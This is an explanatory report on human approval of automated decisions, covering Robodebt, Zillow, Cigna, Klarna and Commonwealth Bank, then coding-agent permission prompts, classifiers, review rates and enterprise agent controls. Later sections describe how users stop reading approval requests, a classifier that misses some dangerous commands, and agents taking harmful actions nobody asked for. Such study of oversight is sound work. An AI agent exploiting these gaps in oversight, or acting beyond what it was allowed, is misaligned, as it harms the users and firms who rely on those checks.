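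The Royal Commission found that the results were often inaccurate, but there is no error rate to compare with Michigan's. Some recipients presumably had underreported their income, but the government cancelled their debts calculated by averaging too, because averaging couldn't distinguish them from the other recipients.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It wanted people affected by automated decisions to have a clear way to seek review, and experts to be able to examine the rules behind the decisions. It also asked the government to consider setting up a body to audit automated systems. None of the recommendations would require an officer to approve each automated decision. The Michigan figures support leaving out that requirement, because an officer who applied the same average would usually have reached the same wrong answer. The commission also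 recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback. In Michigan, staff complaints led the director to switch off the automatic findings.

### Zillow Offers

The Michigan and Australian agencies at first collected money from their mistakes, but Zillow, an American property website, lost money from its own. Its Zillow Offers business used software to estimate what each house was worth, and it bought houses, renovated them and tried to sell them at a profit. In early 2021 Zillow began using its published estimate as the initial cash offer for some homes, according to WebJosh's *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*, a reprinted news story.

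It is unclear how far Zillow's staff could change the software's prices, or whether the company had reduced their power to do so, so the case is weaker evidence about human approval than it may seem. But people did make one important pricing decision. Bloomberg reported that Zillow had recently adjusted its algorithms to make more aggressive offers. Such a change affects every house the firm tries to buy. Raising offers by 2% on 18,000 houses at $400,000 each would cost an extra $144 million.

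Zillow stopped making new offers on houses in October 2021 and announced on 2 November that it would close its home-buying business. According to Fortune (2021), it then owned about 9,800 houses, had agreed to buy another 8,200, and expected to lose 5 to 7% across them. ZDNet reports a third-quarter write-down of about $304 million, and Bloomberg put the expected total at up to $569 million. Zillow also planned to cut its workforce by a quarter.

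#### Software, market or renovation

When Zillow stopped making offers on houses, it blamed a shortage of workers to renovate them. Two weeks later its chief executive said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow also said that a profitable version of the business would need too much capital and make its earnings too volatile.

Slow renovation would have made a pricing error worse. Suppose the software forecast that prices would keep rising by 1.5% a month, and they stopped rising. A house sold after one month would bring in 1.5% less than forecast, and one that took four months to renovate would bring in about 6% less. That 6% is within the range of losses Zillow expected. But the delay alone doesn't explain the write-down, which Zillow attributed to having paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for.

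Fortune (2022) reports that by the spring of 2021 the housing market had become so overheated that the algorithm had difficulty predicting prices. Human buyers might also have expected the boom to continue. An inspector who visited a house could have found a leaking roof, but would have learned little about what prices would be six months later.

HousingWire asks whether the fault lay with Zillow, its algorithm or the business of buying houses this way. Opendoor, a larger rival, stayed in the business, which suggests some of the problem was specific to Zillow. But Opendoor lost heavily when the housing market slowed in 2022, so the business was risky for others too.

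A firm that uses software to price the houses it buys can overpay even if the valuations are right on average, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose the software values two houses, each worth $400,000, at $380,000 and $420,000, and the firm offers those amounts. Only the second owner is likely to accept. Making more generous offers leads the firm to buy more overvalued houses.

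Zillow found out what a house would sell for only months after buying it, so it had little time to learn from its mistakes. Meanwhile it kept growing, and between July and October it arranged to increase its available credit from $1.5 billion to $3.75 billion, according to HousingWire. It borrowed another $700 million on 1 October. A cap on unsold houses would have limited the loss whatever its cause. European trading rules similarly require firms to start a new algorithm with cautious limits. Zillow closed the business without going back to human pricing, so the case can't show whether people would have done better.

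### Cigna's bulk denials

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, could reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Software picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis under Cigna's rules, and doctors signed the denials in batches.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. By comparison, the signers of foreclosure affidavits spent about a minute on each document. One Cigna doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken 20 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

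Proper review would have taken a lot of doctors' time. Cigna had a four-minute target for a different kind of decision, whether to approve a treatment in advance, and some of its doctors complained that this was too short to do a good job, according to a ProPublica article reprinted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. At four minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

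Cigna replied that it had created the system to speed up the approval of claims for certain routine screenings. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna also said it used the technology to check the codes on claims. This defense has some merit. If Cigna's policy doesn't cover a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who examines the rule carefully once may do more good than one who reads 60,000 files. But in that case the signature on each denial isn't a medical review, which Becker's notes that many states require. The file may also contain a second diagnosis that makes the test necessary, and a doctor has to open the file to find it.

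Cigna could not rely on patients to report the errors. PBS cites federal data showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of those denials. At that rate, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have led to about 600 appeals. Outsiders don't know how many of Cigna's denials were wrong. A low appeal rate can mean that most denials were correct, or that patients didn't understand the letter or decided the sum wasn't worth the trouble.

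Some patients sued Cigna in California, arguing that state rules entitled them to a thorough and fair review. Cigna's nominal sign-off became public, but the company is not known to have gone back to reading each file.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month. That was two-thirds of the total, and the average chat took less than two minutes to resolve, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that the company's workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because it didn't replace people who left, and that the chief executive hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

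In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. Klarna began a trial of human customer-service agents who worked remotely and chose when to log in.

The change was fairly small, though many news reports treated it as a retreat from AI. The assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries in 2025, the same share as in its first month. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna hoped the new agents would eventually replace a few thousand human agents at outside contractors, so they would mostly take over work from other people rather than from the assistant. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "still AI-first" and that, apart from these freelance agents, it still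 wasn't replacing employees who left. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

The admission by Klarna's chief executive is some evidence of poor quality, since he had promoted the AI and had little reason to criticise it. But he gave no measurements, and his criticism could apply partly to the outsourced human service that Klarna also wanted to replace. Klarna's published figures were favourable, with response times 82% better since the launch and 25% fewer repeat issues. These figures don't prove that the service was good, because customers who give up may not report the issue again. Klarna could test the AI by randomly assigning similar inquiries to it or to people, then comparing how many customers had their problem solved.

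#### The Australian bank's forecast

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut jobs because it had misjudged the amount of work. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new AI "voice bot" that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that the bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased.

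Even a correct forecast might not have justified the cuts. Divided among 45 workers, 2,000 calls a week is about nine a day each. A call-centre worker could handle more than that unless the calls were very long, though the bank may also have expected other savings.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank (CBA) told Information Age that its assessment had been wrong and the 45 jobs were still needed. It apologised and let the workers stay or take voluntary redundancy, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

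The bot may have handled its share of calls well while total demand rose for unrelated reasons, and none of this is evidence that it gave customers wrong answers. The union's pressure also mattered. Without the dispute, the short-staffed bank might have paid for overtime, let customers wait or quietly hired new people later instead of publicly admitting a mistake.

### How often firms rehire

Employers attributed 54,836 American job cuts to AI in 2025, according to the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. These made up 4.5% of all layoffs that year (The Washington Times, 2026). By the end of May 2026, the firm had counted another 87,714, Forkast reports. These figures depend on the reasons employers give, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming weak sales.

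Estimates of how often firms bring people back vary widely:

| Source of the data | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visier, payroll records | Laid-off employees rehired by the same employer, whatever the reason for the layoff | 5.3% |
| Robert Half, survey | Companies that rehired for the same roles they had cut | About 29% |
| Careerminds, survey | Companies that refilled at least a quarter of the roles they had cut because of AI | 68% |

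The strongest evidence is payroll records covering 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the rehiring rate has been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent rise that Visier can't explain. If companies regularly rehired the people they laid off because of AI, the rate should have risen noticeably, unless such layoffs were still too few to affect it.

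However, a firm that refills jobs with new people has also reversed its decision, and Visier's figure excludes those hires, while Careerminds counts them. HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that Careerminds surveyed 600 human-resources professionals in February 2026, all at firms that had made layoffs in the previous year. About 33% of the firms with AI-led layoffs had refilled a quarter to a half of the roles, and about 36% had refilled more than half. These shares imply that firms with AI-led layoffs refilled at least 26% of the roles on average, with each firm weighted equally.

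Both surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Careerminds sells services to employers that lay people off, and Robert Half is a recruitment firm. Robert Half found large differences between kinds of work, with 44% of companies rehiring in finance and 32% in technology, according to TechSpot. Neither survey includes a comparison with ordinary layoffs. Firms have always refilled some lost jobs once business improved, so part of the rehiring probably has nothing to do with AI.

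Gartner, a research and consulting firm, surveyed 350 executives to find out whether the cuts had paid off. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but that the reductions did not correlate with a higher return on investment. Firms in trouble may be more likely to cut jobs, which could hide a benefit from the cuts. Still, the result gives executives little reason to expect job cuts alone to make AI profitable.

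Rehiring is also only a rough measure of whether a firm gave its software too much freedom. A firm can restrict its software without hiring anyone, as some have done by tightening the rules for their AI agents. It can also rehire people for work the software never did.

Several widely quoted figures are forecasts. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Forrester, another research firm, predicts that firms will quietly reverse more than half of AI-attributed layoffs. Gartner (2025) also expects half of the organisations planning major AI-driven cuts to abandon those plans by 2027. In Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer-service leaders, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. If half of those rehire as Gartner predicts, the reversals will involve about one customer-service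 organisation in ten.

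## How developers supervise coding agents, 2025 and 2026

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank each made one large decision about how much customer service to hand to software. A developer using a coding agent, which writes and changes computer programs, may make a small decision of this kind every few minutes. The software records many of these decisions, so they are better documented than most office approvals.

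### One coding session

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop that charges sales tax twice. The agent reads the code, finds the faulty line and proposes a correction. The developer compares the old and new versions and approves the edit. The agent then asks to run the shop's tests, and the developer agrees. The tests fail because the test database is full of old orders, so the agent proposes a command to delete them. Before approving it, the developer should check that the command names the test database and not the one with real customers' orders.

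The developer can approve a request, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about that kind of command. Letting the agent run one test command without asking gives up very little oversight, but letting it run any Python program gives up nearly all of it, because a Python program can also delete files. With full auto-approve, the agent runs every command without asking.

Afterwards the developer usually submits the changes as a pull request, which colleagues can review before the changes become part of the main code. A reviewer might notice a wrong tax rate, but not that the agent had deleted the customers' orders, because the deletion leaves no trace in the code. The firm therefore needs separate rules for the agent's actions and the code it writes.

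Feng and colleagues base their scale of autonomy on five roles that the user can play. Here they are, applied to the tax error:

| Role | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | The developer finds the fault and asks for a suggested line |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The agent fixes the code while the developer writes a test |
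| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent does the work | The agent asks whether to correct old receipts too |
| Approver | Answers when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential | The developer approves the deletion of the old orders |
| Observer | Reads the log and can only switch the agent off | The developer finds the error fixed |

An "approver" on this scale hears only about obstacles and important steps, so a developer who approves every command is not one. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and approve without thinking. A developer who auto-approves everything but watches the screen and corrects the agent doesn't fit the scale neatly either, because an observer can't give the agent new instructions. Many experienced developers seem to work roughly this way.

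### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude. Some of the data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

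Anthropic attributes these figures to users moving from approving actions to monitoring them. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but other explanations would also fit the figures.

The auto-approve figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning, and the average auto-approve rate would then rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits. Because everyone started with manual approval, some users may also have wanted auto-approve all along but taken a while to find the setting. The users who interrupt the agent may not be the ones who auto-approve, since both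 rates are averages over many people.

Developers most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to stop something dangerous. A developer who is watching can stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but an agent on auto-approve can delete a database before the developer has finished reading the command.

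#### Less involvement in complex tasks

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls made by agents that its customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Experienced users may also take on more of the complex work.

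This doesn't necessarily mean that people neglect dangerous work, because complex tasks aren't always risky. A compiler takes a lot of work to write, but the developer can test it before anyone relies on it, while a single simple command can erase a year of orders. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so users had some influence without approving each step.

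Claude classified each task by its complexity and by whether a person was involved. Anthropic's staff checked a sample and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a task as having no human involvement, but sometimes wrong when it labelled a task as having some. The true shares with human involvement are therefore probably below 87% and 67%. The auto-approve and interruption rates don't depend on these labels, but the whole study covers only one company's products. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and it used the results to argue against requiring people to approve every action.

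### How closely people read the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic ended manual approval as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Under the new default, a separate automated check, called a classifier, blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI offers a similar mode for its coding agent, Codex, in which a separate model decides whether the agent may go beyond its normal limits.

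Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests. A perfectly attentive user would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which suggests they read the plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a request to run the tests.

Many users had arranged not to see the permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to allow certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

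#### A test with dangerous commands

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Citigroup's traders had likewise grown used to dismissing warnings.

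The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong. Developers may be more careful with their own company's database. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The fall over a session could be due to fatigue, though people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic published the test to justify the new default, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

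Suppose a developer whose time costs $100 an hour takes five seconds to read a request, at a cost of about 14 cents. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and developers catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the request is worthwhile under the cost rule when the possible damage exceeds about $10,000. If they catch 5%, the threshold is about $28,000. Losing a live database could easily cost more than that, but overwriting a scratch file would not. Needless requests about scratch files may also make the developer less likely to notice a command that threatens the database.

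Anthropic ran its classifier on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937 (89%). The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their judgment to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate by just over half a percentage point. A person who received only a few requests a day might read them more carefully, but the test didn't cover that.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and probably used the two for different work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that weren't flagged.

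### How much autonomy developers say they would accept

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers to describe in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and which work they did not want it to handle. Three AI models sorted 1,535 answers from 448 people by the most autonomy each answer would allow, and researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the models.

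In 74% of the answers, AI could at most produce work that took effect after a person approved it. In another 10%, AI could go ahead unless someone vetoed the work, and in 16% it could do the work almost entirely on its own.

Developers can hold these preferences and still use auto-approve heavily. A developer might let an agent run any command for an hour, then review the pull request before merging it. The code takes effect only after that review, so the developer might reasonably say that nothing takes effect without approval, but the commands took effect when the agent ran them.

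The researchers then looked for what predicted the answers:

- Developers with more experience of AI, and those more comfortable with risk, accepted more autonomy. Years spent building software made no clear difference.
- Developers accepted less autonomy for tasks that they enjoyed and identified with.
- Compared with writing code, they accepted more autonomy in testing, code review and security work, and much less in design, planning, mentoring and communication.
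- Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. Once they did accept AI's work, accountability had no clear effect on whether they still required sign-off.
- They were more willing to give up required sign-off on mentally demanding tasks.

The last two results are a concern for firms that rely on personal responsibility to keep approval careful, because a developer who feels responsible for a demanding task may still want to avoid the checking.

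The measured factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in the answers. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49%, so how far a developer would trust AI depended in large part on something about that person that the survey hadn't measured.

Microsoft encourages its staff to use AI, so developers elsewhere may be more cautious. About 15% of the 8,000 people invited responded, and the researchers excluded many respondents, including 412 who gave no useful written answer. Those who remained probably had stronger opinions than most.

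### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who used coding agents. They had planned to ask about autonomy using the five roles, but people who tried an early version found the roles slow and difficult to interpret. The final survey instead used a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

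About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the less careful code reviewers, the share was 67%, and a difference this small could easily be chance.

Often approving at least one type of request without close review is a fairly low bar, because the survey listed seven types and some deserve little attention. Approving a familiar command at a glance can be sensible. But 21% of respondents often approved a more serious action, the reading of passwords or other sensitive files, without close review, and 36% did the same for access to the internet or outside services. An agent with both kinds of access could send a password to a stranger without changing any code.

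Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. A diff shows exactly what has changed, but a person approving a command has to predict what it will do. Approving a command might be more like reviewing a diff if the user first saw the consequences, such as "deletes 41,000 orders from the live database". Wu and colleagues suggest such previews but haven't tested whether they work.

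#### Why knowing about incidents went with less care

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This is a correlation and does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

People who use agents all day have more chances to hear about incidents and to get tired of approving requests. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, but they couldn't adjust for the number of requests each person received or the kind of work they did. The effect could also run the other way, if approving too freely leads to incidents that people then tell others about. Some respondents may have ticked more boxes throughout the survey. Only 46 people said they knew of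 no incident, so the size of the difference is also uncertain.

The survey's other results have similar limits, because it recorded what developers remembered about their habits at one point in time and nobody observed them at work. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and didn't report using more safeguards. A relaxed attitude could explain both the greater autonomy and the lighter review, so this doesn't show that autonomy made developers less careful.

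#### Differences between people

Respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. This suggests that developers did not mainly adjust autonomy to stakes they agreed on, since security work would then have received consistently low ratings and documentation consistently high ones.

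The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because some people choose high numbers on any scale. However, the Microsoft study also found large differences between individuals, and it used written answers instead of a scale. About 70% of the variation fitted neither pattern. Part of this could come from developers who distinguish between activities in different ways. For example, one might let an agent write tests freely but supervise its planning closely, while another does the opposite.

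### Who reviews the finished code

If developers approve an agent's commands without much thought, reviewing its code matters more. Counts of these reviews are available, but pull requests record only that someone reviewed the code, not how carefully.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Human reviewers had gone from reviewing 89% of all pull requests to 68%, and from leaving written comments on 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%.

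People at this company reviewed more code, but the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. At the two review rates, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. The automated reviewers may have replaced the people well enough, or the lost human reviews may not have caught much. Even at the start, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The revert rate also doesn't measure slower damage, such as code that works but becomes hard to maintain.

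He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. The fall in review seems to have come from the volume of code rather than from greater trust in AI's work.

In open-source projects, whose code is public, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many projects also leave few records of review for human-written code. In projects with both kinds of pull request, a human or AI reviewer had looked at 71% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the human ones. Human reviewers had looked at almost equal shares, 30% and 31%.

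About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' work in these projects were instructions to an agent, such as "fix this" or "run the tests", so a recorded human review may contain no judgment of the code. A careful review may also go unrecorded if the developer merges the agent's work without comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts only formal reviews by someone other than the author, in open-source projects for AI research and development. The median gap in review rates between AI-written and other pull requests was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%.

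| Study | Pull requests | Share with a human review |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | All, at one company | 89%, falling to 68% |
| *Comprehension Audits* | Not AI-written, in AI research projects | About 80% |
| *Comprehension Audits* | By people running fleets of agents | Below 30% |
| Duma and colleagues | Agent-written, in projects with both kinds | 30% |
| Duma and colleagues | Human-written, in the same projects | 31% |

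The levels aren't comparable, because the studies cover different projects and define "review" differently. Comparisons within each study are more useful and suggest the amount of code one person submits matters more than whether an AI wrote it.

Developers give a similar account in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They attribute review fatigue to larger and more numerous pull requests, pressure to be productive, and submitters who take too little care over their own code. They say this fatigue can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Some firms have concluded that humans should not review code at all. The software company StrongDM includes this rule in its instructions to agents.

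### One written rule, many developers

Suppose a firm's policy requires a person to approve every command. One developer reads each request, another approves 200 a day without reading them, and a third has pre-approved all Python programs and so sees few requests. The first two both comply, though the first will catch far more harmful commands, and the third may believe that one blanket approval is enough. If all three can reach the live database, the firm's risk depends heavily on the least careful of them.

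Some staff won't know their firm's rules on AI. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports that 59 of 65 people interviewed at one software organisation were unaware of any AI policy or unclear about its details. The interviews didn't establish whether a policy existed, and findings from a single organisation can't show how common this is.

A firm can enforce the most important parts of its rule whatever each developer's habits. An agent with no password for the live database can't log in to it, whoever is using the agent. Administrators can also set Claude Code's default mode for everyone, or add blocks that users can't waive in auto mode. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions need approval, and that they review a record of what the agents did. Only 20% of their respondents logged or audited agents' actions.

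Outside those limits, some variation in supervision is probably harmless. A developer testing an idea in an isolated copy of the code has little reason to approve each command, even if a colleague who maintains the payment system should. Demanding the same attention from both would needlessly exhaust the first developer's patience.

Developers would have far fewer requests to read if only dangerous actions needed their approval. Claude estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study were irreversible. For an agent that makes 500 calls a day, that is about four requests instead of 500, provided that the software can identify the right four. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test, so a firm using it would still need to block the most damaging actions outright.

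The firm could also occasionally show its developers harmless imitations of dangerous commands and measure how often they catch them, much as airports test their screeners.

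## How companies set approval rules for AI agents, 2025 and 2026

A bank whose agents work through thousands of credit files can't rely on someone watching and stepping in when an agent goes wrong, as a developer can with a coding agent, so it has to decide in advance where an agent must stop for a person. More firms now face that decision. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

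### Short runs and limited access

The people who build agents have given the most detailed account of how firms run them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot.

Sixty of these respondents answered a question about steps, meaning single actions such as looking up a record. In 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Short runs keep errors from building up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. But a step limit doesn't cap the harm, because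 an agent can pay the wrong account in a single step.

Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of their agents' tasks. One agent, which prepares requests for insurers to approve a patient's treatment, always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't add new tasks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

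Several teams set hard limits on what their agents could access, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention. At one company, an agent that investigates faults can read the live systems but not change them, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it.

To check output, 74% of respondents relied on people, 52% had another AI model judge the answers, and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. All the interviewed teams that used an AI judge combined it with human review. The judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring answers plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample lets the firm estimate the error rate among answers that nobody would otherwise check.

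Only 31 people answered the question about checking. Even if they were a random sample, the true share relying on people to check agents' work could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The question also covered testing during development, so the result doesn't mean that a person approves 74% of agents' actions. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and studied agents that had reached at least a pilot, so their sample leaves out most of the failures. Models have improved a lot since those interviews, and some firms probably now allow longer runs.

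In examples from late 2026, people still review agents' work or take responsibility for the result. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy, an American utility, that coordinate simulations of the electricity grid while engineers review the results and make the decisions. DBS, a Singaporean bank, uses chains of 70 to 80 agents to help prepare credit memos, and its staff remain responsible for the final analysis. Each week, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests written by agents and reviewed by people, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). Lorica warns that most accounts of this kind come from the companies or their suppliers.

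A person who reviews work at the end of a long chain of agents may find early errors hard to catch. If an early agent misreads a borrower's revenue and later agents build on the figure, the analyst receives a fluent memo in which every ratio is consistent with the wrong number. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error, so the analyst has to go back to the borrower's accounts.

### What the executive surveys asked

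Surveys of executives cover many more firms, but most come from companies with something to sell. EY and KPMG advise firms on AI. HFS Research carried out its survey with Genpact, an outsourcing company, and Dynatrace sells monitoring software. Amazon Web Services and Workato, an automation company, sponsored a survey by Harvard Business Review's research service (Fortune, 2025). The technology news site VentureBeat surveys its own readers and panel members, who choose whether to take part (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

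Two larger surveys were not limited to one company's readers. EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 leaders (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*), and the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review, July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | Fully trusting agents with core processes | 6% |
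| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members | Allowing some production changes on automated tests alone, or building towards it within a year | 56% of those with agents |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | Executives | Having defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not decide alone | 49% |
| EY and Oxford Economics, 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | Letting agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
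| EY and Oxford Economics, 2026 | The same 1,754 | Having monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents | 6% |
| Vanson Bourne, 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers at firms with over $500 million in revenue | Using AI that acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes processes with no approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI |
| HFS Research and Genpact | 545 senior executives | Keeping human approval over key decisions | Nearly 80% |

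These answers are more compatible than they seem. A company with 100 agents might let two reset passwords without approval but require a person to approve every loan. Its managers could truthfully say that people approve key decisions and that some of its AI acts alone. Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. Because that figure counts decisions rather than agents, one busy agent could change it a great deal.

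#### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

VentureBeat asked whether firms let changes go into production (the live systems that customers use) based on automated tests alone. In August, 32% already allowed this for certain low-risk agents or changes and 24% were building towards it. The combined share was 56%, down from 75% in July. Over the same period, the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

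Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point fall. About 118 of the August respondents worked at firms with autonomous agents. If July's group was the same size, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The fall would be within the usual margin of error only if July's group had fewer than about 26 respondents.

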